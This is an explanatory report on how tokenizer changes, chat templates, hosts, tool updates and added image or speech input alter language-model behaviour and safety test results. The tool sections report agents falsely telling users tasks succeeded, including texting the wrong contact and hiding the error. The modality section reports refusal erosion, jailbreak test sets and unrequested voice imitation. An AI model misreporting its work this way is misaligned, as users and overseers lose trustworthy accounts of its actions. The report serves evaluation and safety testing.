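When a developer fits a new tokenizer to an existing model, much of the model still reflects how the old tokenizer split text. Two groups of researchers have measured how sensitive models are to changes in these splits. In paired tests, both kept the model, its vocabulary and the questions the same and changed only the splits, for example by giving the model "d" and "ose" instead of "dose".

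Zheng and colleagues used 20 sets of test questions, mostly in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) used six sets in 27 languages. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

| Model | Study | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 93.4% | 90.8% |
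| Llama-3.1-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much across many languages as it did in the mostly English tests. Language may not account for the whole gap, because the two studies used different questions and drew their random splits differently. Still, a developer who checked a refitted model only in English could easily miss a large loss in other languages. The problem may be worse than the table shows, because Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of their main results. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so there was little room to vary the splits.

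Unusual splits break a text into more tokens, which could itself hurt a model's performance. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this by using only splits within 5% of the normal length. Most of the performance loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters regardless of length.

The averages also combine very different results on different tasks. With random splits, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 39.6% on a set of difficult science questions but only from 71.0% to 67.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Some splits improved accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. This means at least a third of the answers changed even though the questions contained the same digits.

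All these models had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Models without it did far worse. Given text split into single characters, they wrote words such as "haviin", and fewer than a third of their words appeared on a list of 10,000 common English ones. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that models treat the unusual splits as spelling mistakes. A model that only continues text imitates the mistakes, while a tuned model answers in its normal style. A good result for a tuned model is therefore weak evidence about its untuned version. As Ghosh and Jyothi point out, safety training can also depend on how the text is split, so a refitted model needs new safety tests even if its accuracy doesn't drop.

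Ghosh and Jyothi tried to reduce the sensitivity by training Qwen3-8B on many different splits of 1,116 English questions. In the best version, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative loss from random splits was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it. They call the training an effective remedy, but these results show that it improved accuracy while leaving the model about as dependent on the tokenizer as before.

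These results can't predict exactly what a real tokenizer replacement will do. A well-designed tokenizer splits words more sensibly than a random process, which should make the loss smaller. But it also brings new tokens with newly built vectors, which neither study tested.

### Chat templates and hosts

A language model may receive different tokens even if the tokenizer stays the same, because software adds text to a conversation before encoding it. This text includes the chat template, the fixed markup that shows the model where system, user and assistant messages begin and end. The system message holds the developer's instructions. During training, a model learns to rely on one template.

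When a model's weights are open, any company can download them and sell access to the model. Each host chooses its own serving software, which applies the template, runs the model and interprets the output. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K2 model with open weights and then received many complaints about tool calls. A tool call is structured text that the model outputs to call an external function, such as a web search.

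Moonshot built a test of 4,000 requests to compare hosts, and an engineer ran it on Kimi K2 with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that, with identical tools and requests, the model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 248 on vLLM. All the calls on Moonshot's service were valid, meaning that their format and parameters matched the tool's definition, compared with 218 of those on vLLM.

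The engineer traced the failures to three faults in how vLLM worked with the model's files. The worst removed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code explicitly declares. Kimi's code accepted the setting for this marker but did not declare it, so vLLM dropped the setting without an error message, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

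Another fault affected conversations that contained an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure, and the template printed that structure, including its brackets, into the model's input. The last fault involved the model's output. Kimi labels each tool call with the word "functions", the tool's name and a number, but when its input contained old conversations with other labels, it sometimes left out "functions". vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the output, then crashed and discarded the call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting the old labels before passing them to the model.

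Moonshot corrected the model's template files, and vLLM then produced 1,325 tool calls, 1,007 of them valid. Nobody had changed the weights.

Two common measures would have missed this improvement. The share of tool calls that were valid fell from 88% to 76%, because the broken version rarely attempted a call. vLLM returned a response to 3,997 of the 4,000 requests both before and after the repair, so a monitor that checked only for responses would have shown no difference.

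Most of the 318 remaining errors seem to have a different cause. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service has a safeguard that prevents the model from writing such a call, but vLLM lacked it. The official score of 100% was therefore for the model with this safeguard, which a host that downloaded only the weights did not get.

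### Comparing hosts of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for many hosts on 15 November 2025. It uses two measures. One is the share of tool calls that are valid. The other is how closely a host agrees with the official service about when to call a tool. If P is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official calls that the host also made, then:

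similarity = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For the repaired vLLM, P was 82.0% and R was 85.2%, which gives a similarity of 83.6%. Moonshot also ran its own service several times and found an average similarity of only 84% between runs, because the model chooses its words partly at random. By this measure, vLLM differed from the official service about as much as the official service differed from itself. Without the repeated runs, nobody could have known whether 83.6% indicated a fault. Moonshot set the lowest acceptable similarity at 80%.

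| Service | Similarity | Tool calls | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM, repaired | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but its decisions about when to make one often differed from the official service's. Together's decisions were closer to the official service's, but some of its calls were invalid. A test that used only one of these measures would have missed the problem with one of the two services.

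A host's result for one model is weak evidence of how it will perform with another model. On the same day, DeepInfra's share of valid calls was 100% for this version of Kimi K2 and 86.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. Together's share was higher for the Thinking version, at 84.6%, than for this version.

Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi K2, so it has an interest in showing that other hosts are worse. It has published the test program and half of the requests, which lets hosts check the results. A larger limitation is that neither measure shows whether a call was useful, so a host could match the official service perfectly and repeat all its mistakes.

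Hosts also differ in more than their tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the early complaints about low test scores to incorrect randomness settings. After those were fixed, the company still found widespread differences between hosts.

### Checks for each change

The most useful check for a new template or host, and one of the easiest, is to save the final lists of token numbers that the old and new software send to the model and compare them. If the lists match for a conversation, then g′(z) = g(z), and the model receives exactly the same input as before. Replacing a camera or scanner never allows such an exact match. The saved conversations should include awkward cases, such as empty messages and old tool calls, because two of the three vLLM faults appeared only in cases like these.

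Identical input isn't enough if the host processes it differently. Some hosts round the weights to save memory, and others use different settings for randomness or a different parser. Moonshot's newer test suite therefore has a separate check for each kind of fault:

- Requests with forbidden settings show whether the host rejects them. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a version of this check, counts only an explicit rejection, so a server that happens to crash doesn't pass.
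- Reading text in images takes about five minutes and finds gross errors in image handling. A longer set of picture questions tests image processing more thoroughly.
- Competition mathematics problems require very long answers, which expose rounding errors and memory faults that short answers hide.
- Tool-call requests measure validity and similarity, as before.
- Programming tasks test the whole system over many steps.

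The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. That is practical for a host changing its software, but probably not for every customer who wants to check a host.

When a test fails, the developer also needs to know which part to repair. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), which covers the company's serving software, separates failures caused by the parser or server from those caused by the model. It also tests answers that arrive all at once separately from those that arrive piece by piece, since either can fail without the other.

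| Change | What to check | Earlier results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model with a new tokenizer | Everything, as for any new model, plus all limits that count tokens | None, though the test questions are reusable |
| New tokenizer on an existing model | Accuracy in every language in use, safety tests, limits that count tokens | None without a new measurement |
| New chat template | Token numbers for saved conversations, then the model's answers wherever they differ | Those for conversations with identical tokens |
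| New host or serving software | Token numbers, settings, rounding of weights, parser, safeguards | Those on the model's answers, if the tokens, weights and settings all match |

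## Updates to the tools a language model calls

Moonshot AI tested every host of Kimi K2 with the same tool definitions, but in ordinary use the tools change too. Other companies often run the tools an assistant depends on and can update them without telling the assistant's developer. A call that used to work may then fail or do something different, even if the model, tokenizer and chat template stay the same.

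### A tool call, step by step

Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to language models. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, describe how a call travels through it. Suppose a user asks for an hour-long security review with Grace and Erin:

1. The assistant's software asks a calendar server for its tools. It puts a tool description for each one into the model's input, meaning the text and parameter list that tell the model what the tool does and how to call it.
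2. The model reads the descriptions and chooses the tool that creates events.
3. It fills in the parameters: a title, a duration of 60, and Grace and Erin as "attendees".
4. The software may ask the user to approve the call, then sends it to the server.
5. The server acts and returns a result, such as "accepted".
6. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the model makes another call or tells the user that the meeting is booked.

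An update can therefore change what the model reads before it acts, what its call does, or what it reads afterwards. Two example updates to the calendar come from tests in Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Experience Rot*. One renames "attendees" to "guests", and the other measures duration in seconds instead of minutes. The table shows how the consequences differ if the model makes its old call after each update.

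| Update | Server's response to the old call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New field name, unknown fields rejected | Error | The model can read the error and try again |
| New field name, unknown fields ignored | "Accepted" | A meeting without participants |
| Duration in seconds | "Accepted" | A meeting that lasts one minute |

The new field name appears in the parameter list, but the new unit may not appear anywhere, because 60 is a valid number in both versions. Like the Sentinel-2 offset, this change can be reversed, here by multiplying each duration by 60, but only if someone knows that the unit changed.

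### Errors that never appear

Whether a bad call causes an error depends largely on how the service states its rules. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent altered values to live commercial services from 27 vendors. The services returned an error in all 111 cases where a call broke a rule stated in machine-readable form, such as a list of allowed values, but 44 of 61 violations failed silently when only the written description stated the rule. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" but no records and no error for "vice_president".

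Only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public documentation had a machine-readable rule. The researchers work at Monid, which sells access to such services, and every test call went through Monid's checker. Some rejections of bad values may have come from that checker, so services called directly might reject fewer.

Models notice tool errors much more reliably than wrong results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault, so some of the 58.8% is probably not real detection. A renamed parameter that caused an error did not clearly reduce the share of tasks the models completed correctly.

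Early research on changing tools covered the easier case, in which the tool returns an error message. ToolEVO, released in 2024, trained models to use these messages to adapt to changed tools. Such training can't help with the one-minute meeting, which produces no error message.

### How often tools change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 published MCP servers for *MCPEvol-Bench*. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The most common changes included new tools, new optional parameters and reworded descriptions.

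In a separate survey, the team tested 1,869 remote servers every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. More than a quarter failed in the first week, so the sample probably includes many servers that nobody maintains. A business that uses a few well-maintained servers would probably see fewer outages, but not necessarily fewer updates. Liu and colleagues note that servers run by companies usually change more often.

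To measure the effect of updates, the team wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers with 1,272 tools. Each task needed several tools. Claude Opus 4.5 then edited the servers' code in five rounds, choosing one of 11 kinds of edit each time, with instructions to keep the original functions working. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds. Another language model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the task.

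| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The declines are relative to each model's starting score. GPT-5.4's 13.7% decline means that its average rating fell by about one point out of ten. The three strongest models started with almost the same score, but Opus declined much less than the other two.

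The team's choice of tasks may exaggerate the harm. The team generated tasks from the original servers and kept only those a model could complete with the original tools. Some tasks may have passed because they happened to suit those tools, in which case any change to the tools, even an improvement, would tend to lower the scores.

A second experiment makes this more likely. Liu and colleagues tested 50 real older versions of servers on 86 tasks, and scores were lower with these than with the current tools. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 6.63 with the older versions and 7.56 with the current ones. Liu and colleagues present the results as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem, but they show only that a mismatch between task and version lowers scores. Tasks written separately for the new versions would help distinguish the effect of a mismatch from the effect of updating.

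### Which edits did harm

Nine of the 11 kinds of edit lowered scores. The table shows the three most harmful and three that did little.

| Edit | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and reword related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Reword a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its function to another | −0.13 |
| Remove parameters | +0.08 |
| Replace a tool with an updated one | +0.10 |

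These estimates are rough. Most servers received several edits, and the team divided the change in score equally among them.

One of the team's examples shows how a new description can do more harm than a replaced tool. A user wanted morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The model originally gave the ticket tool the names of the two cities, and the tool returned trains between all their stations. An edit then added to the parameter's description that another tool could look up station codes. This led the model to look up two codes, search only between those two stations and miss the other trains, even though the original call would still have worked.

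Errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while incorrectly formatted calls and choices of the wrong tool did not increase significantly. A monitor that counted only invalid calls would have missed most of the additional errors.

Removing a tool looks harmless in this table only because the edit moved the tool's main function elsewhere. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested real losses of function with ProEvolve, a program that generates successive versions of a set of tools. In an online shop, it first added functions, then added shortcuts, then removed some tools or routes to information. After the removals, four of five models did worse than with the original shop. GPT-5's success rate rose from 56% with the original shop to 77% with the shortcuts, then fell to 45% after the removals. Its average number of tool calls rose from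 8.1 with the original shop to 20.6 after the removals, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed.

ProEvolve used new tasks for each version. This avoids favouring the original tools, but some of the differences between versions may come from harder or easier tasks. MCPEvol-Bench avoided this problem by keeping the same tasks, but those tasks suited the original tools.

Reorganising a set of tools may be riskier than reformatting each one. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on the same tasks with differently arranged tools. Merging all the tools into one lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success much more than changing how each tool was written did.

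### Results for newer models

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are successors to models in MCPEvol-Bench. It used two sets of 25 tasks, altered by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making something incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score on professional work and 12.6% on tasks with software tools, while Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%.

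These results show that newer models remain sensitive to what they read about a task, but not whether they handle tool updates better. Only a quarter of the kinds of alteration concerned tools, and the others affected the user's request, the written procedures or the earlier conversation. The team also introduced some deliberate falsehoods, which a competent developer would avoid.

*AgentPerturb* includes a closer analysis centred on another model, Hunyuan-3-High, in which rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. In MCPEvol-Bench, adding a tool did slightly more harm than rewriting a description. The false descriptions in *AgentPerturb* may explain the difference. Both studies found that changes to text alone can do considerable harm even when every call still runs.

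### Irrelevant results and false success

An update can also change what a tool returns. For example, the owner of a recipe service might add sponsored recipes to its search results. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) presents WildAgtEval, a benchmark whose complications include this kind of irrelevant information. The paper compares how ten models from 2024 and 2025 perform with and without each complication, but it does not test a real update.

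Irrelevant information did the most harm of the four complications in the main comparison, cutting the average share of correct calls from 59.8% to 47.0%. This is a drop of 12.8 percentage points, or 21% of the starting score, the baseline used in MCPEvol-Bench. The paper gives the loss as 27.3%, which matches the difference divided by the lower score. In one conversation, a user asked for details of the fifth and seventh recipes in a list, and the model fetched two sponsored recipes instead.

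Models also sometimes reported success after doing something other than what the user asked. One user wanted to text the last person who had messaged them, but the message tool returned an error and a hint that only recent history was available. Instead of requesting fewer messages, the model texted the first person in the contact list. It then reported that the message had been delivered, which hid the error from the user.

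### Agents that remember the old tool

Many agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools repeatedly, keep notes on how they did earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of memory and two other aids on GPT-5.4 after the fifth round of edits. Memory raised the model's score from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of the loss from the original 7.23. Reflection, in which the model reviews its own attempts, raised the score to 6.60, and a separate planning step raised it to 6.52. These gains don't show that the aids helped the model adapt, because the same aids might also have raised its score with the original tools.

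ProEvolve's results were less favourable. Records from earlier versions reduced the number of tool calls for most models but did not raise their success, and often lowered it. This result and the earlier one may be compatible if memories help when they match the current tool and otherwise do harm.

Xu and colleagues had six models do one task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then a similar task on either the same version or one that had been changed without notice. When the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, agents without earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and experience with the other version lowered it to 23%.

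Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100%. Agents often repeated "attendees" even though the current tool description used "guests". In 347 of 348 failures, the agent told the user that the task was done.

The table shows how often agents with outdated experience succeeded when the team added something to the task.

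| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of the update | 50% | |
| Instruction in the system message to read the documentation | 29% | |
| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Reading back the result works in both cases because the agent sees what the server did, but it takes more than twice as many model calls. Not every model had the problem, as Qwen3.8-Flash read back its results unprompted and nearly always recovered. None of the six models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the services were small simulations, so the percentages may not apply to a leading model with real tools.

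An agent's memory is part of its configuration. If a developer tests an updated tool with a fresh agent, the test may pass even though agents with months of notes fail in daily use.

### Permissions, confirmations and refusals

MCPEvol-Bench, WildAgtEval and ProEvolve measure how well agents do their tasks, but not whether an agent still respects its permissions after an update, asks for confirmation before a risky action or refuses a harmful request. ProEvolve lists permission limits among its topics for future work.

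Kim and Kang show how a user's approval of a tool call can fail to protect them. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates a repository, a storage space for code. If a call gives only the repository's name, version 1.4.0 of the server makes the repository private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. A model that has read the description for 1.4.0 may leave out the privacy setting because private is the default. If an operator returns the server to 1.3.0 while the call waits for approval, the user approves a call that was meant to create a private repository, and the server creates a public one.

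The researchers reproduced this with the real server software but intercepted the requests instead of creating repositories. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol with an invented tool whose default recipient changed while a call was waiting for permission. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient, even though the server had sent a notice that its tools had changed.

One remedy is to ask for approval again whenever a tool's description changes, but this misses changes in behavior that leave the description the same. One version of the database tool DBHub allowed a call to alter data in read-only mode, while a later version with the same relevant description rejected that call. Another remedy is to run each call only on the exact version the model saw. In a test with six pending calls, this stopped three dangerous calls but also three harmless ones. Kim and Kang's method worked out what each call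 would do on the new version and blocked only the three dangerous ones. It requires experts to review how each server's code behaves. Without this review, stating "private" explicitly in the GitHub call kept the repository private on both versions.

These experiments cover approvals for single calls. Some assistants also let a user approve a tool once for all future calls. If that approval depends only on the tool's name, it could also apply to a new version that can do more.

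There is indirect evidence that refusals can change too. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an internal signal associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones in three small open models. Rewriting the tool descriptions from a structured format into plain text raised the AUC for this separation from 0.740 to 0.885 in Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller gains in the other two models. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense but keeping the structure changed the AUC much less.

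A reformatted description could therefore weaken refusals even if the tool does the same thing. Pan and colleagues did not test updates, and a change in an internal signal doesn't always change behaviour. But a safeguard based on their finding, which judges each request using plain-text tool descriptions, raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models. An update that only adds a tool may also affect refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a tool is visible to a model, before anyone tells the model to act.

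### Contract tests and replay

A contract test sends fixed calls to a tool and checks that it still does what its users rely on. For the calendar, a test could create a 60-minute event, read it back and check that it ends an hour after it starts. Replay uses records of real runs, including the user's request, the tool descriptions, the model's calls and the results. A developer can send the old calls to the new server, or rerun the model on the old requests with the new descriptions.

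The table applies these checks to three updates: the renamed field on a server that ignores unknown fields, the new unit, and the reworded train description.

| Check | Renamed field | New unit | Reworded description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the tool descriptions | Found | Missed if the unit is not stated | Found, but its effect is unknown |
| Contract test of the reply's format | Missed | Missed | Missed |
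| Contract test that reads back the result | Found | Found | Missed |
| Send recorded calls to the new server and compare what it stores | Found | Found | Missed |
| Run the model with new descriptions and recorded results | Found if the model uses the old name | Missed | Found if the model's calls change |
| Run the model with the new tools on a test account | Found if the task fails | Found if the task fails | Found if the task fails |

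A contract test will miss a change that none of its inputs trigger. For example, a test with a one-hour meeting would miss a change that affects only meetings that run past midnight. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that models had to repair after documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. They listed the possible repairs for each task and tried several checks on them. Checks that used only typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen after reading the release note, cut this to 6.5%.

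That improvement may be smaller for programs that models write freely. Among wrong programs from GPT-5.6-luna that ran without errors on typical inputs, the extra input reduced the share that passed from 71% to 48%, though there were few such programs. The method also requires a release note that mentions the change, which a silent update may not have.

Sending recorded calls to a new server can create real events, payments or messages, so this test needs a test account. It also can't show how the model would respond to a new tool description. Running the model with recorded results avoids the side effects, but those results come from the old tool. If the model makes an unrecorded call, the developer has no result to return. A simulated tool can supply one, but Li and colleagues point out that simulators follow the documentation, and no documentation states that a service will silently ignore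 a parameter.

Randomness makes the comparison even harder. In Kraishan's tests, two runs of the same model on the same task, with no inserted fault, left the tools in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. At that rate, a developer who replays 100 tasks would usually see between 54 and 73 end as before by chance alone, so 60 matches after an update is no evidence of harm. As with the repeated runs of Kimi K2, the developer first needs to know how much results vary between runs of the old system.

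The records used in the test should come from the agent's own work. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's history with one they had written, which included a step that checked the result, success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%. The agents copied the check along with the old call. A test that used the written history would have hidden most of the problem.

Ordinary records also contain few harmful requests or risky actions, so developers have to add them. For each one, the test should check what the server did as well as what the model wrote. If an agent asks for confirmation before all 300 test payments, it could still skip confirmation in up to 1% of such cases, according to the 3/n rule.

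## Adding images, speech or tools to a text model

Developers also give language models new abilities. A model that only read and wrote text may start to accept photographs, hold spoken conversations or use tools. Researchers call each kind of input or output, such as text, images or speech, a modality. Developers can still run the old text tests on the expanded model, but its refusal of a typed request may be poor evidence of how it will respond when the same request is spoken aloud, or when it has the tools to carry the request out.

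### How a language model receives pictures and sound

Pictures and sounds have no rows in the table where a language model looks up the vectors for its tokens, so developers join an encoder to the model, a network that turns a picture or a recording into vectors. In a common design, a picture goes through three steps:

1. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares and produces a vector for each one.
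2. A small connecting network converts these vectors to the length and range of values that the language model uses for tokens.
3. Software places the converted vectors alongside those of the user's words, and the language model processes them all together.

Speech works in much the same way, with short slices of sound instead of squares.

An encoder turns a spoken question into vectors that differ from those the model receives when the same question is typed. The model learned to refuse harmful requests from text examples, whose vectors are rows of its embedding table, and the encoder's vectors match none of those rows exactly. Further training on pictures or recordings paired with text teaches the model to connect the two forms. If that training contains no harmful requests, it doesn't directly teach the model to refuse them in the new form.

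Two things have then changed at once. The extra training has turned the model f into f′, and the request arrives through a new interface g′. The change in the rate of harmful answers is the sum of two differences:

R(f′, g′) − R(f, g) = [R(f′, g) − R(f, g)] + [R(f′, g′) − R(f′, g)]

The first bracket is the effect of the training, measured on typed requests. The second is the effect of the new input, and measuring it requires the same requests in both forms.

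### Refusals before and after vision training

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how adding image input affects a language model's safety. They trained Llama-2 Chat 7B, which already refused most harmful requests, to process images. Automatic filters first removed unsafe text and images from the training data, so harmful examples are unlikely to explain the results. They also used a similar model, Tulu-2 7B, and tested several ways to repair any loss of safety.

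| Model | Harmful answers, SorryBench (text) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (text) | Harmful answers, picture tests | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 before vision training | 6.5% | 10.9% | | 68.0% |
| Llama-2 after vision training | 26.2% | 58.1% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed into the training | 15.8% | 48.6% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples added afterwards | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
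| Tulu-2 after vision training | 36.9% | 68.3% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Safety training on text | 19.6% | 43.7% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Safety training on pictures with text | 4.6% | 25.4% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Vision training quadrupled Llama-2's harmful answers on SorryBench, even though those requests contained no pictures. The paper's headline text result, a rise from 10.4% to 54.4%, depends mostly on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, so it is less informative about ordinary use.

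Lee and colleagues conclude that vision training erodes the model's safety knowledge. Given the last column, the model may instead have remained about as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones while becoming less likely to refuse anything. Before the training, it also refused 68% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). If a refusal counts as a flag, as in the screening clinic, Youden's index for SorryBench and the harmless questions rose from about 0.26 to 0.54 after the training, and with WildJailbreak it stayed near 0.2. This comparison is crude because one program judged whether answers were harmful and another searched for words typical of refusals. Whichever explanation is right, a language model has no recall threshold that staff could simply reset.

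The picture tests use different requests from the text tests, so subtracting the text-test rate from the 96.2% rate on picture tests does not isolate the effect of adding pictures.

The repairs of Tulu-2 are better evidence that safety training on text does little to reduce harmful answers to prompts with pictures. Training on text nearly halved the rate of harmful answers on SorryBench, a text test, but lowered the rate on picture tests only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Training on examples with pictures lowered the rate on picture tests to 14.0% and also worked better than text training on text prompts. However, the two sets of examples came from different collections and may differ in quality.

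With safety examples mixed into its vision training, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of picture prompts on average, but to 39.5% on SIUO, a set in which the picture and the words are each harmless and only the combination is unsafe. Adding the examples after vision training worked on every set, but the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions, and its average score on ordinary picture tests fell from 64 to about 42. Nearly all of that fall came from one test, where the score dropped from 61 to 2, so the model may have stopped answering in the expected format rather than lost its ability to interpret pictures. Lee and colleagues recommend merging the weights of a safety-tuned model with those of a model that has good vision, and report that this improves safety without reducing helpfulness.

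A developer can avoid the training effect by leaving the language model's weights unchanged and training only the parts that connect the encoder to it. The model then processes a text-only request exactly as before, so the old text results still hold. Early vision models were built this way, but many developers have since trained the language model as well because this improves how it handles pictures.

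### GPT-4o and the converted text tests

OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, images and sound. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks and tests, describes how the company reused its text tests for speech. A text-to-speech program read the test requests aloud, GPT-4o answered in speech, and the company's usual text classifier scored a transcript of the answer.

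In the main comparison, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with text and 93% with speech. It avoided needless refusals 81% of the time with text and 82% with speech. OpenAI concludes that refusals transfer strongly from text to audio. The difference is small, but unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%. Given these averages, anywhere from 2% to 12% of the individual safety results could have changed between text and speech.

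A second comparison, in the card's appendix, includes the text model that was already in use, so it separates the two effects.

| | Existing model, text | Voice model, text | Voice model, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe answer | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| No unsafe answer about non-violent wrongdoing | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| No needless refusal | 91% | 89% | 91% |

Comparing the first two columns shows the difference between the models, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of speech. Neither is large. Unsafe answers were much rarer here than in the main comparison. The card does not explain why, but the gap suggests that the choice of requests mattered more than the modality.

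Converted tests can cover only what the written requests contained. OpenAI lists several gaps and ran separate tests for some of them.

| Missing from converted tests | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Accents | Safety behaviour did not vary across 27 English voice samples from many countries |
| Tone, background noise and several people talking | A limitation of the method; there was anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened safety |
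| The sound of the answer | In rare cases, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked |
| Requests that make sense only with audio | Correct refusals to identify a speaker by voice rose from 83% in an early version to 98% |

Text-only tests could not have revealed the imitation of a user's voice, because the transcript looks normal. OpenAI added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice and stops the conversation if they differ. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice.

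The company also kept its existing text filter by running it on transcripts of the conversation. Unlike the converter for satellite images, transcription loses information, including tone of voice, so the filter can catch a violent sentence but can't detect a threatening tone.

### The same words from a child

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much speech models' behavior depends on information that a transcript leaves out. They tested eight model versions in English and Chinese, starting with matching text and audio. Most models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, going from 82.5% of English requests in text to 92.1% in clean audio.

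Account numbers and passwords were an exception. When a request contained one and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it in 23.9% of cases with text and 77.7% with clean speech. The open models disclosed slightly less with speech than with text, so speech does not increase disclosure in every model. Models also fail the test if they repeat a number the user has just supplied, which some users would want.

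The larger failures came from requests that are harmless as text. In one example, the same question about how to drill holes in a wall is asked in an adult's voice and then in a child's. In another, a speaker with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. The team told every model beforehand that the right answer might depend on the voice or the background. It then measured whether the model could identify the cue when asked directly, whether it took the cue into account in its answer, and whether it did so when the cue was also written out.

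| Model | Cue | Identified when asked | Taken into account from audio | Taken into account when written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
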